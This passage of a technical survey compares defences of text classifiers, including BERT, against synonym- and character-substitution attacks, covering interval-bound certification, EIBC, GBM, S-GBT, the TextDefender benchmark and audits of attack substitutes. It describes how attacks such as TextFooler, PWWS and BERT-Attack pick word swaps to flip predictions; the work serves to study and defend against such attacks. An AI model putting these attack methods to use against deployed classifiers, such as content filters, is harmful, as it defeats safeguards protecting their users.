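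Adding a second coordinate to the earlier example shows how one layer works. If "superb" is at (1.6, 1.0), "splendid" is at (0.6, 0.0), and the layer subtracts the second coordinate from the first, both words score 0.6. That counts as positive, so swapping them has no effect. But the box runs from 0.6 to 1.6 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 1.0 in the second. Its centre scores 0.6 and the radius $r$ is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, so the range is −0.4 to 1.6. The proof fails because this range includes negative scores. The lowest score comes from the corner (0.6, 1.0), which isn't the vector of any word.

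Moving each word halfway towards the midpoint, to (1.35, 0.75) and (0.85, 0.25), leaves both scores at 0.6 but halves the radius. The range becomes 0.1 to 1.1, so the proof succeeds. The classifier was already safe against this swap, and moving the vectors only made that provable.

Interval bounds get looser with each layer, because the layer's ranges form a new box that again contains impossible combinations. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no numbers for interval bounds on BERT, on the grounds that they grow exponentially with depth and become too loose to use.

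### Drawing the box later

A designer can avoid some of this slack by transforming each word's vector before drawing the box. In the example, passing both words through the subtraction first gives 0.6 twice, so the range is a single point. Jia and colleagues added a layer that does this for every word separately:

$$\phi(w) = \mathrm{ReLU}(A\, v(w) + b)$$

Here $v(w)$ is the word's fixed GloVe vector, and training adjusts $A$ and $b$. The layer can rotate the vectors so that a box fits the synonyms more closely. On IMDB reviews set aside for tuning, a CNN reached 72.5% certified accuracy when the box was drawn after the layer, but at most 52.2% when the box was drawn before it or the layer was left out.

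This layer is in effect a learned embedding. Jia and colleagues measured the average width of each word's box relative to the spread of the whole vocabulary, so that rescaling the vectors couldn't affect the result. The box was narrower than in GloVe for 78.2% of the words that have synonyms after box training, compared with 54.5% after ordinary training.

Huang and colleagues let the attacker change at most three words per sentence. Separate boxes for each word would allow every word to change at once, so they used a different region. They took every version of a sentence with a single swap, tripled the distance each swap moved the word's vector, and used all the weighted averages of the resulting points and the original. A text with three swaps is the average of three points that each contain one tripled swap, so the region includes it. The program passes the tripled points through the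 first layer, records the smallest and largest value of each output, and continues with ordinary boxes.

### Training for the proof

Interval bounds say almost nothing about an ordinary classifier, so both teams made the bounds part of the training objective. Jia and colleagues minimise

$$(1 - \kappa)\, J(x, y) + \kappa\, J_{\text{worst}}(x, y)$$

where $J$ is the usual classification error, and $J_{\text{worst}}$ is an upper limit on that error, computed from the worst scores within the ranges. Training starts with each box shrunk to a point and gradually expands it to full size. Using full-size boxes from the start lowered the CNN's certified accuracy from 72.5% to 67.6%, and that of a model that averages word vectors from 68.8% to 46.6%.

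They tested 1,000 IMDB reviews and all 9,824 SNLI test pairs. The attack is the genetic one, and all figures are percentages.

| Texts | Classifier | Certified, ordinary training | Attacked, box training | Certified, box training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Bag of words | 0.8 | 70.5 | 68.9 |
| IMDB | CNN | 0.1 | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| IMDB | LSTM | 0.0 | 64.7 | 63.0 |
| SNLI | Bag of words | 2.3 | 75.0 | 72.7 |
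| SNLI | Attention | 1.4 | 73.7 | 72.4 |

The exact share of texts classified correctly under every allowed substitution lies between the values in the last two columns, which are never more than 2.3 points apart. For the CNN on IMDB, computing the certificates took five seconds, while running the attack took over three hours. Adding random synonym swaps to the training texts instead gave that CNN 35.2% accuracy under attack and 0.3% certified accuracy.

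This training lowered the CNN's clean accuracy on IMDB from 89% to 81%. The model classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, so it wasn't memorising them. Making the network deeper or wider didn't help. Jia and colleagues suggest that computing tighter bounds might. That would fit the example above, because training against a loose box forces the classifier to handle points that no text can produce.

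They also considered giving all linked words the same vector, which would make the proof trivial. But chains of synonyms joined 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary into one group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". This explains why Dong and colleagues lost so much accuracy when they merged whole chains.

### What the choice of embedding changes

Huang and colleagues used smaller classifiers, with one convolutional layer and frozen word vectors. On sentences from film reviews, box training lowered clean accuracy from 84.8% to 81.7% and raised accuracy over all allowed word swaps, checked exhaustively, from 69.8% to 76.5%. Training on attacked examples scored only 1.9 points lower on the exhaustive check. No sentence had more than 5,136 variants, so an attack during training could find most of the harmful ones. With changes to single characters, a sentence could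 have over 1.4 million variants, and the gap grew to 47 points (73.1% for box training against 25.8%).

For models trained without boxes, the proof usually failed even when the exhaustive check found no error. Huang and colleagues suspected that GloVe places synonyms too far apart, so they ran the test with counter-fitted vectors described earlier. The largest gain in verified examples was for an ordinarily trained model facing one swap, but gains were also clear for two and three swaps. Accuracy under attack also rose, while clean accuracy fell slightly. Because the vectors were frozen, training could not pull the synonyms apart again.

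### The theorem behind EIBC

Counter-fitting wasn't designed for provable robustness, and its vectors can still leave wide boxes around synonyms. In 2023, Wang and colleagues proposed the Embedding Interval Bound Constraint (EIBC), a loss modelled on FTML that narrows the boxes directly. They justify it with a theorem on how box width limits what can be proved.

Let $m$ be the lead of the top-scoring class over another class on the unaltered text. Let $g_1$ be the furthest that the top score can fall according to the bounds, and $g_2$ the furthest that the other score can rise. The lead that the proof can guarantee is then

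$$m - g_1 - g_2$$

The proof in their Appendix A follows these gaps backwards through the network. A layer with weights $W$ multiplies them by at most $|W|$, and a function such as ReLU multiplies them by at most its steepest slope. At the embedding, what remains is the widest gap between a word of the text and one of its synonyms in each coordinate:

$$G_j = \max_{w \in x} \; \max_{w' \in S(w)} \; |v(w)_j - v(w')_j|$$

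Both $g_1$ and $g_2$ are therefore at most some constant weights times $G$, and narrowing $G$ raises the lead that the proof can guarantee.

The argument assumes a fixed model, in which $m$ and the constants don't depend on $G$, but training changes both. EIBC changes $m$ by moving the vectors of the words in the text. If every word had the same vector, $G$ would be zero, but the classifier couldn't tell texts of equal length apart. Training the later layers changes the constants, and larger weights can cancel the benefit of narrower boxes, just as they can cancel a uniform shrinking of the embedding. So the theorem gives a good reason to narrow the boxes but doesn't certify any text. To certify a text, the defender has to run interval bound propagation on the finished classifier.

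### The loss on the widest gap

For one word, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \sum_j \max_{w' \in S(w)} |v(w)_j - v(w')_j| \;-\; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{\tilde{w} \in N} \min\big(\lVert v(w) - v(\tilde{w}) \rVert_1,\, \alpha\big) \;+\; \alpha$$

where $N$ is a set of $M$ random words and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences in all coordinates. The first term takes the farthest synonym in each coordinate and adds up the gaps. The rest has the same form as in FTML: it pushes random words away until they are $\alpha$ from $w$.

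Unlike EIBC, FTML averages over a word's synonyms, and this difference matters for a proof. Suppose a one-dimensional embedding places seven of a word's eight synonyms at the same point as the word and the eighth at a distance of 4. FTML's average distance is 0.5, but the box must include the distant synonym, and EIBC's first term is 4.

The two losses also treat words with several meanings differently. In the earlier example of a word with three synonyms at 0 and two at 1, FTML minimizes the average distance to the synonyms, so it moves the word all the way to 0. EIBC minimizes the largest distance, so it moves the word to 0.5, equally far from both groups regardless of their sizes. The two groups move closer together only if their own losses move them.

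Wang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10 for every dataset. Yang and colleagues measured an average Euclidean distance of 8.54 between GloVe words, which corresponds to a Manhattan distance of roughly 120 in 300 dimensions. If the vectors start at that scale, the push has little effect at first and mainly keeps the vocabulary from collapsing as synonyms move closer together.

As with FTML, the choice of distance strongly affects the results. When EIBC was combined with box training, certified accuracy on IMDB was 84.78% with Manhattan distance, 81.47% with Euclidean and 60.60% with Chebyshev. Box training without EIBC reached 76.73%, so adding EIBC with Chebyshev distance lowered certified accuracy.

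### Certified accuracy with frozen and jointly trained vectors

Wang and colleagues trained the classifier in two ways. In the frozen version, EIBC adjusts GloVe vectors for 20 epochs, and the classifier then trains on the frozen table for one epoch with the ordinary classification error. In the joint version, EIBC adjusts the embedding while box training adjusts the rest of the network. On IMDB, joint training takes 30 epochs, half as many as their box training without EIBC, and about half an hour on one graphics card.

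The tests used IMDB, short film-review sentences (SST-2) and a Yelp set with 560,000 training reviews. This Yelp set is different from the five-rating one in the FTML tests. The first three rows of the table use TextCNN, a convolutional network that reads two, three or four words at a time. SAFER and CISS (from *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*) use BERT and derive their guarantees from randomly altered copies of the input. The figures are certified accuracies in per cent.

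| Method | Classifier | IMDB | Yelp | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box training | TextCNN | 76.73 | 88.72 | 69.15 |
| EIBC, frozen, ordinary training | TextCNN | 72.37 | 89.51 | 66.86 |
| EIBC with box training | TextCNN | 84.78 | 93.66 | 76.95 |
| SAFER | BERT | 69.20 | 80.63 | – |
| CISS | BERT | 75.25 | 90.47 | – |

Adding EIBC to box training raised certified accuracy by 8.1 points on IMDB, 4.9 on Yelp and 7.8 on SST-2, enough for a small convolutional network to beat the methods built on BERT. The CISS paper reports a slightly higher 76.45% on IMDB, but the ranking stays the same. The type of convolutional network made little difference, since a simpler one with EIBC and box training reached 84.40% on IMDB.

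With the fitted vectors frozen, a model given one epoch of ordinary training came within 4.4 points of box training on IMDB and slightly surpassed it on Yelp. Wang and colleagues stopped after one epoch because further ordinary training lowered certified accuracy. Ordinary training does nothing to keep the later layers' weights small, and larger weights widen the ranges.

This is compatible with the FTML experiments, in which classifiers on frozen vectors remained robust after ordinary training, because those experiments measured accuracy under attack. Growing weights can make a robustness proof fail long before an attacker can change the prediction by swapping in a synonym.

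Part of EIBC's gain on IMDB comes from a difference in vocabulary. Jia and colleagues deleted every word missing from the counter-fitted vocabulary, while Wang and colleagues kept such words if GloVe had a vector for them, because deletion would have left some short texts empty. The attacker's list has no synonyms for these words, so a classifier could raise its certified accuracy by relying on them without becoming robust in any useful sense. When Wang and colleagues repeated the IMDB test with the smaller vocabulary, box training scored 76.16% and EIBC with box training scored 82.40%. This reduced EIBC's advantage from 8.1 points to a still substantial 6.2.

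The genetic attack, run on 1,000 texts, gives an upper estimate of robust accuracy. On IMDB, accuracy under attack was 86.1% for EIBC with box training and 77.1% for the frozen version. These figures exceed certified accuracy by about one point with box training and five points for the frozen version, so certification understates the frozen version's robustness more. FTML's CNN scored 81.4% under the same kind of attack, but the networks and vocabularies differed.

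### Clean accuracy and the cap

The cap $\alpha$ involves the same trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness as in FTML, and certified accuracy is highest at an intermediate value. Wang and colleagues plot this trade-off only for the frozen version, on IMDB.

The joint version's clean accuracy on IMDB was at least 84.78%, its certified accuracy, because a certified text must also be classified correctly when unaltered. This is higher than the 81% clean accuracy of the CNN from Jia and colleagues, which supports their suspicion that loose boxes caused some of the loss in accuracy.

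### Hiding some of the synonyms

Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when the defender knows only part of the attacker's synonym list. For each word with $n$ synonyms, they randomly chose $\gamma n$ of them (rounded up) for training, then certified the trained classifier against the full list. They varied $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.7 on IMDB and SST-2. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a word with eight synonyms kept one for training.

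Box training alone lost certified accuracy quickly as $\gamma$ fell. The frozen version of EIBC was fairly stable, and EIBC with box training scored highest in most cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that robustness in the embedding carries over to unseen substitutions better than robustness in the rest of the network.

One plausible explanation is that pulling "superb" and "splendid" towards their shared synonym "excellent" also brings them closer to each other, even if the defender never sees them as a pair. But the random selection also makes the test easier than it sounds, because two words are often on each other's lists, and a link missing from one list can remain in the other. If each word keeps half its synonyms, a mutual link disappears from both lists only a quarter of the time. Even if each word keeps only one synonym in eight, about 23% of mutual links remain in at least one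 list.

The hidden words also came from the same counter-fitted space as the visible ones, so the test shows that EIBC can fill gaps in a known list, but not how well it would work against an attacker with a different thesaurus.

### Limiting the network's sensitivity

A synonym swap can change a score only as much as the distance between the vectors and the network's sensitivity allow. EIBC reduces the distance. Bouri and Saoud instead reduce the sensitivity, with a method called Growth Bound Matrices (GBM). Let $F_i$ be the $i$-th output of a layer and $x_j$ the $j$-th number in its input. The matrix $M$ contains an upper limit on every slope,

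$$\left| \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j} \right| \le M_{ij} \quad \text{for all inputs}$$

so changing the input by $\delta$ changes the output by at most

$$|F_i(x + \delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\, |\delta_j|$$

Training minimises a weighted sum of the classification error and all the entries of $M$. For a CNN, each entry is the largest filter weight that can connect that input to that output, so the penalty keeps those weights small. On IMDB, it cut the sum of the CNN's entries from 10,475 to 4,010. The method doesn't use a synonym list in training, which is an advantage over EIBC and FTML, but it also does nothing to bring a particular pair of synonyms closer together.

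GBM took 25 seconds per epoch to train a bidirectional LSTM on IMDB, compared with almost five minutes for box training. In a test on 500 IMDB reviews, BERT scored 90.6% under TextFooler with GBM and 10.3% without a defence. GBM was much less effective with S4, a newer type of network for long sequences. The defended model scored 49.4% under PWWS and 42.6% under the particle swarm attack.

Bouri and Saoud describe their best IMDB result as 84.3% "certified robust accuracy", but their results list the same number as the LSTM's accuracy under the particle swarm attack. GBM's 84.3% covers only the substitutions that attack tried, while EIBC's similar figure of 84.78% covers every allowed substitution.

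The inequality could in principle support real certificates, but a defender would have to extend the limits from the layer to the final class scores and check for each text that the label can't change. The published matrices cover the CNN's convolution and pooling or a single step of the LSTM, and Bouri and Saoud don't report how many texts such a check would certify.

### Adding curvature

*S-GBT*, released in June 2026 by a team that includes Bouri and Saoud, adds a penalty on curvature, meaning how quickly the slopes themselves change. A table of numbers $T_{ijk}$ limits the second derivatives, and the change in the output obeys

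$$|F_i(x + \delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\, |\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}\, |\delta_j|\, |\delta_k|$$

This bound is weaker than GBM's, although the paper presents it as a stronger guarantee. $M$ already limits the slopes for all inputs, so the first sum is a valid bound by itself, and adding a second sum that is never negative can only loosen it. Curvature would help if the first sum used the actual slopes at $x$, which are often much smaller than the worst case. The penalty might still improve training by making the network smoother, but this would need to be tested experimentally.

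*S-GBT* reports a headline result of 90.7% certified robust accuracy for a CNN on Yahoo! Answers. This is again accuracy under the particle swarm attack, measured on 1,000 texts that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack. Because the figure excludes texts the model gets wrong without an attack, it can exceed the CNN's accuracy on unaltered texts, which is only 63.3%, compared with 72.6% for the undefended CNN.

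The older defences in the same table have no such advantage. Their figures are identical to those of Yang and colleagues, who drew 1,000 texts at random from the whole test set, and Bouri and Saoud also sampled at random. Multiplying S-GBT's figures by its clean accuracy makes them roughly comparable. For example, 0.907 × 63.3% is 57.4%. The last column below gives the adjusted figures for two of the three attacks. All figures are percentages.

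| Texts | Classifier | Attack | SEM | FTML | GBM | S-GBT, published | S-GBT, share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | CNN | PWWS | 62.2 | 81.1 | 76.3 | 80.3 | 63.8 |
| IMDB | CNN | Particle swarm | 61.5 | 81.1 | 84.3 | 92.3 | 73.3 |
| IMDB | LSTM | PWWS | 61.9 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 86.1 | 76.1 |
| IMDB | LSTM | Particle swarm | 62.2 | 78.8 | 84.3 | 92.4 | 81.7 |
| Yahoo! | CNN | PWWS | 53.8 | 65.1 | 66.2 | 88.6 | 56.1 |
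| Yahoo! | CNN | Particle swarm | 51.9 | 65.0 | 67.3 | 90.7 | 57.4 |
| Yahoo! | LSTM | PWWS | 57.0 | 67.8 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 58.4 |
| Yahoo! | LSTM | Particle swarm | 55.4 | 67.8 | 68.6 | 89.8 | 59.6 |

After this correction, S-GBT still beats SEM in every row, but it scores below GBM in every row and below FTML in all but one. Its reported lead of 23.4 points over GBM on Yahoo! Answers becomes a deficit of about 10 points. Much of the loss comes from clean accuracy, which the curvature penalty seems to have lowered from 72.8% to 63.3% for that CNN.

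GBM and FTML perform similarly, with GBM ahead in five of the eight rows. GBM does better under the particle swarm attack, while FTML usually does better under PWWS. No published study compares GBM or S-GBT with EIBC.

The attacks may also have differed. In Yang and colleagues' tests, every attack took its replacements from the counter-fitted sets. Bouri and Saoud set the same limits of eight neighbours and a distance of 0.5, but they also describe PWWS as using WordNet and the particle swarm attack as using HowNet. If their attacks did use those sources, the GBM and S-GBT columns measure resistance to different substitutions from the SEM and FTML columns, so small differences between them mean little.

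## Tests with synonyms the defence has not seen, 2020 to 2026

SEM, DNE, ASCC, FTML and EIBC all rely on a list of synonyms, and in almost every test described so far the attacker had to choose from the same list. The main objection to the resulting scores has four steps:

1. The defender takes a synonym set $S(w)$ for each word and trains until swaps within the set barely affect the classifier.
2. In the test, the attacker may replace $w$ only with words from $S(w)$.
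3. The test therefore measures little more than whether the training worked.
4. Real attackers can use any word, so the score is a poor guide to how the classifier would do against them.

The first two steps describe the published tests correctly. Even in EIBC's test with hidden synonyms, the hidden words came from the same source as the visible ones. The third step is slightly too strong, because a defence must also keep apart words that should lead to different labels. Dong and colleagues found that merging whole chains of synonyms lowers accuracy with or without an attack. High robust accuracy therefore shows that a defence both groups synonyms and keeps those other words apart, though only for the words on its list.

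Defenders can reply to the fourth step that they have to assume some set of harmless changes, because a classifier that ignored every substitution would give the same label to "a superb film" and "an awful film". If a good lexical graph captures most real synonyms, an attacker who wants to preserve meaning will mostly choose words the graph already links.

This reply works well only if the two lists overlap heavily. Suppose any one of ten possible swaps in a text would change the label, and the defender's list has a 90% chance of covering each swap. If these chances are independent, the list covers all ten only about 35% of the time. Real lists can overlap much less. *SemRoDe* found an overlap of 1.6% between counter-fitted and WordNet substitutions.

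### TextDefender

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, compared eleven defences in a benchmark called TextDefender, where defences cannot use the attacker's synonym list. The attacker's synonyms came from counter-fitted vectors. Defences that needed a list had to take one from ordinary GloVe vectors.

The two lists still had a lot in common. About 70% of the words in the defender's list were also in the attacker's vocabulary, and for those words the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms. Li and colleagues don't report the share of the attacker's synonyms that were also in the defender's list, which matters more for robustness.

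Four rules limited the attacks:

- The altered text had to have a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original, according to a program that turns sentences into vectors.
- Each word had at most 50 candidate replacements.
- The attacker could change at most 30% of the words in an AG News article and 10% in an IMDB review.
- The attacker could query the classifier at most 50 times per word of the text, or about 10,400 times for an average review.

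Li and colleagues used TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack. They left out the genetic and particle swarm attacks because these were slow and did poorly under the query limit. TextFooler and TextBugger replace words with near neighbours in a vector space. BERT-Attack uses BERT, a masked language model, to predict which words would fit in a given position, so it has no synonym list that a defender could copy.

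Of the eleven defences, only DNE and ASCC train on blends of synonym vectors. The table compares them with SAFER, which combines the outputs for many randomly altered copies of a text, and with FreeLB++, which uses no synonyms. During training, FreeLB++ moves the input vectors in the direction that most increases the error, with no fixed limit on the distance. The classifier is always BERT, each attack ran on 1,000 texts, and the figures are accuracies in per cent.

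| Texts | Defence | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 |
| AG News | DNE | 93.9 | 28.7 | 28.2 | 42.4 |
| AG News | ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 37.0 | 32.7 |
| AG News | SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 41.2 | 39.3 |
| AG News | FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 |
| IMDB | None | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| IMDB | DNE | 90.4 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 27.0 |
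| IMDB | ASCC | 87.8 | 19.4 | 14.1 | 11.0 |
| IMDB | SAFER | 91.5 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| IMDB | FreeLB++ | 93.2 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |

DNE and ASCC helped in every column, but the classifier still misclassified more than half the texts. BERT with ASCC on IMDB scored between 11.0% and 19.4% in TextDefender, far below earlier results. Dong and colleagues reported 70.2% under the genetic attack, and Yang and colleagues measured between 63.1% and 69.5% under four attacks.

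Besides using a different synonym list, attackers could now choose from 50 candidates per word instead of eight. To isolate the effect of the list, Li and colleagues gave three defences the attacker's synonyms and repeated the AG News test.

| Defence | TextFooler, shared list | TextFooler, separate lists | TextBugger, shared list | TextBugger, separate lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNE | 44.9 | 28.7 | 42.2 | 28.2 |
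| ASCC | 39.0 | 28.2 | 44.2 | 37.0 |
| SAFER | 46.6 | 31.8 | 55.4 | 41.2 |

With the shared list, DNE raised accuracy under TextFooler by 25.8 points over the undefended model. With separate lists, it raised accuracy by 9.6 points, 37% of that gain. Under TextBugger, DNE kept only 25% of its gain, while ASCC kept 46% under TextFooler and 65% under TextBugger. Much of the benefit therefore came from sharing the list with the attack. But even with the shared list, neither method reached 45% accuracy, so sharing explains only part of the gap between TextDefender and the earlier tests.

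TextDefender also put defenders at a disadvantage by giving them synonyms from ordinary GloVe vectors, which are a poor source because they place antonyms close together. WordNet, PPDB or a combination of several graphs would be a more sensible choice. The benchmark tests defenders with a mediocre synonym list, and does not measure how much a good one would help against an unfamiliar attacker.

Li and colleagues also found that the way a defence combines the classifier's outputs on copies of a text can distort the results. SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler was 31.8% when it added up the classifier's scores over all copies, but 78.6% when it counted each copy's predicted label as one vote. Votes are often nearly unanimous, so a single swap rarely changes the count and the attacker can't tell which swaps are promising. An attack that doesn't rely on scores might remove much of this advantage.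 Li and colleagues therefore recommend adding up scores when testing a defence, and did so in their main comparison.

### Candidates from a masked language model

Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, retested DNE and ASCC with TextDefender's limits on the attacks. They added two language models, RoBERTa and XLNet, and a set of Yelp reviews. Luu had also worked on ASCC, so the retest of ASCC isn't fully independent. The table gives percentage accuracy under BERT-Attack.

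| Texts | Model | No defence | ASCC | DNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | BERT | 39.0 | 32.1 | 52.3 |
| AG News | RoBERTa | 44.5 | 49.1 | 54.5 |
| AG News | XLNet | 37.9 | 41.6 | 44.1 |
| IMDB | BERT | 1.0 | 11.2 | 20.6 |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | 0.1 | 11.8 | 16.0 |
| IMDB | XLNet | 1.4 | 10.5 | 26.6 |
| Yelp | BERT | 2.8 | 12.2 | 43.8 |
| Yelp | RoBERTa | 9.0 | 4.5 | 45.2 |
| Yelp | XLNet | 7.2 | 12.8 | 41.3 |

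DNE helped in all nine rows, by 6 to 41 points. Its training includes synonyms of synonyms, which may prepare the classifier for a wider range of words. ASCC helped less, and in two rows it did worse than no defence. Across all three attacks in the retest, including PWWS and TextFooler, ASCC did worse than no defence in 5 of 27 comparisons, and DNE did worse in one. ASCC also lowered BERT's clean accuracy by 2.8 to 3.8 points.

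Nguyen and Luu's own defence doesn't use synonyms either. They train a second network to imitate the vectors a language model produces for whole natural texts. At test time, the defence replaces each text's vector with the closest imitation it can find. On AG News, this raised BERT's accuracy under PWWS from 39.2% to 70.0%, compared with 34.0% for DNE. But under BERT-Attack on Yelp, DNE did better, with 43.8% against 28.6%.

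Neither TextDefender nor Nguyen and Luu tested SEM or FTML, and no one appears to have published a test of either method under BERT-Attack. SEM and FTML probably bring listed synonyms closer together than DNE or ASCC does, but neither trains the classifier on anything outside the list. Their results could therefore fall further than those of DNE or ASCC when an attacker uses unlisted substitutes.

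### Training on one source and testing on another

*SemRoDe* reports a more complete test. Formento and colleagues trained BERT on substitutes from one source at a time, then attacked each trained model with substitutes from four sources. Their method trains BERT so that its vectors for whole texts before an attack overlap, as a group, with its vectors for the texts after the attack. The figures are accuracies in per cent on sentences from film reviews, where accuracy without an attack was about 86%.

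| Substitutes in training | PWWS (WordNet) | BERT-Attack (BERT) | TextFooler (counter-fitted) | TextBugger (GloVe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 | 32.6 | 13.8 | 5.8 |
| WordNet | 37.0 | 45.8 | 38.2 | 28.2 |
| BERT | 38.2 | 46.6 | 40.0 | 29.4 |
| Counter-fitted | 37.8 | 44.6 | 39.0 | 28.6 |
| GloVe | 37.4 | 47.6 | 39.4 | 28.8 |

The source of the training substitutes made almost no difference. A model trained on WordNet substitutes did nearly as well against counter-fitted ones as a model trained on them, even though the two sources hardly overlap. Robustness can therefore carry over between lists, at least at this modest level, possibly because the method acts on the vector for the whole text, where different swaps may have similar effects. An embedding defence has to deal with each word separately. Formento and colleagues didn't test any method that reshapes word embeddings, but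 they did test FreeLB++. It reached only 16.4% under TextFooler, so its strong results in TextDefender don't hold everywhere.

The shared-list problem also affects other recent defences. In *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) used a modified TextFooler to compile a dictionary of harmful swaps, and their defence reverses any of these swaps it finds in a text. On IMDB, its F1 score was 97.4 under TextFooler, 92.4 under BERT-Attack and 88.4 under PWWS. They note that the TextFooler result is expected because the defence uses the same dictionary as the attack.

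### Whether the substitutes are synonyms

A defence's list might also fail to cover an attacker's words because they aren't synonyms at all. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee sorted the substitutes from several sources into five categories, using WordNet as the standard:

- **Right sense:** a synonym for the meaning that the word has in the text.
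- **Wrong sense:** a synonym for another of the word's meanings.
- **Inflected or derived form:** for example, "recommends" or "recommendation" for "recommend".
- **Antonym.**
- **Other:** any remaining word.

The WordNet figures come from 26,600 swaps that PWWS made in 4,140 successful attacks on a BERT classifier of AG News articles. The figures for the other sources come from the top 30 candidates for each word that TextFooler replaced in the same kind of article. "BERT, word hidden" means that BERT guesses a missing word, while "BERT, word visible" means that it sees the original word. The figures are percentages, converted from counts where necessary.

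| Source | Right sense | Wrong sense | Inflected or derived | Antonym | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet, swaps made by PWWS | 20.2 | 75.4 | 3.8 | – | – |
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.7 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 90.7 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 96.4 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.5 | 1.9 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 93.3 |

PWWS chose a synonym for the right meaning 20.2% of the time. In one article it changed "around the world" to "around the cosmos" and a poisoned politician's "blood" to "lineage". It made about six swaps per article. If each swap has a 20.2% chance of being right, independently of the others, all six are right in about one text in 15,000.

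The audit probably makes the substitutes look somewhat worse than they are. A program assigned a meaning to each word, and its mistakes can put good synonyms in the wrong category. WordNet also divides meanings finely and lists no synonyms for many words, so some acceptable replacements count as "other". Still, many of the "other" words are clearly wrong. In an article about a private space flight, TextFooler replaced "million" with "billion" and "its manned rocket" with "its desolate bomb". After these changes, classifying the article as world news instead of science would be somewhat understandable.

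The filters that attackers use catch only some of these errors. Chiang and Lee tested how well the similarity of two words' counter-fitted vectors separates right-sense synonyms from other substitutes, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Vector similarity scored 0.980 against antonyms but only 0.627 against wrong-sense synonyms. Comparing whole sentences works no better. Replacing words with antonyms lowered sentence similarity about as much as replacing them with synonyms, and similarity was still around 0.8 after ten random common words were swapped in. TextDefender's similarity rule also compares whole sentences, so it can't guarantee that the altered texts kept their meaning.

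### When ignoring a swap is an error

A test counts a classifier as robust when its answer stays the same, whatever the new word means, so it gives the wrong result when the new word is an antonym. In "the film was superb", a masked language model may produce "awful" as a substitute for "superb" because it fits the sentence. A classifier that still answers "positive" is wrong, but the test counts that answer towards robust accuracy.

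Antonyms are rare among the candidates, but an attacker needs only one. TextFooler changes about nine words in an AG News article. Going by Chiang and Lee's averages, an attacker using BERT with 30 candidates for each word would have between 0.5 and 0.8 antonyms per article. Antonyms matter more for sentiment than for news topics, since "profits rose" and "profits fell" are both business news. Counter-fitted vectors produced no antonyms in the audit, which is an advantage of pushing antonyms apart.

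Wrong-sense and unrelated words create the same problem less obviously. If they change the correct label, low accuracy under attack makes an undefended classifier look weaker than it is, and high accuracy may mean that a defended one has stopped responding to meaning. The audit's results don't apply directly to FTML's synonym sets, which contain at most eight close neighbours instead of 30, but they suggest that defenders should check any such list before training a classifier to ignore differences between its words.

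In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked people whether the attacks' word swaps preserved meaning. Ten workers rated each of 100 swaps per attack on a seven-point scale, with the surrounding words shown. The average rating was above 5 ("somewhat agree") for only 24% of TextFooler's swaps, 13% of PWWS's and 7% of BERT-Attack's.

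Hauser and colleagues then estimated how many whole attacks were valid, counting an attack only if every swap in it was. If a share $P$ of swaps is valid and an attack makes $i$ swaps with probability $p(i)$, the valid share of attacks is about

$$\sum_i p(i)\, P^i$$

For TextFooler, 24% of attacks with one swap would pass, compared with 6% of those with two swaps and 1.4% of those with three. Across all attacks, the estimated share that would pass was about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS and under 2% for BERT-Attack.

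This standard is stricter than necessary for testing a classifier, because a text's meaning can change while its label stays the same. Enhos and colleagues asked five English teachers to label 100 reviews altered by their own attack. On average, the teachers gave 95.6 of the reviews the original label, although they rated the similarity to the original text at only 3.6 out of 5. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they tested different attacks and this one changed only about 5% of the words. For sentiment, the label is the better test of whether a classifier made an error. Hauser and colleagues' ratings are more relevant to the claim that the attacks replace words with synonyms.

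Stricter attacks succeed far less often. When Hauser and colleagues required a word similarity of at least 0.8 and a sentence similarity of at least 0.9, TextFooler's success rate against undefended BERT fell from 85.0% to 7.5% on AG News and from 90.5% to 11.1% on short Yelp reviews. These limits also exclude some valid swaps, but the results suggest that much of the weakness embedding defences repair comes from poor substitutes.

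The weakness may lie in rare words. The words that TextFooler removed from AG News articles occurred a median of 736 times in the training texts, while the words it inserted occurred a median of 18 times. DNE and FTML address this by updating the vectors of rare synonyms. The words BERT-Attack inserted were much more common, with a median of 344 occurrences, so the same remedy should help less against it.

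### AdvGraph and Chinese characters

Li, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Model Robustness By Incorporating Adversarial Knowledge Into Semantic Representation*, used a graph to defend against character substitution rather than synonym substitution, and tested the defence against an adaptive attack. People who post insults or spam in Chinese often replace a character with one that looks or sounds similar, as in 智樟 for 智障 ("idiot"). Human readers still understand the message, but a filter may fail to detect it.

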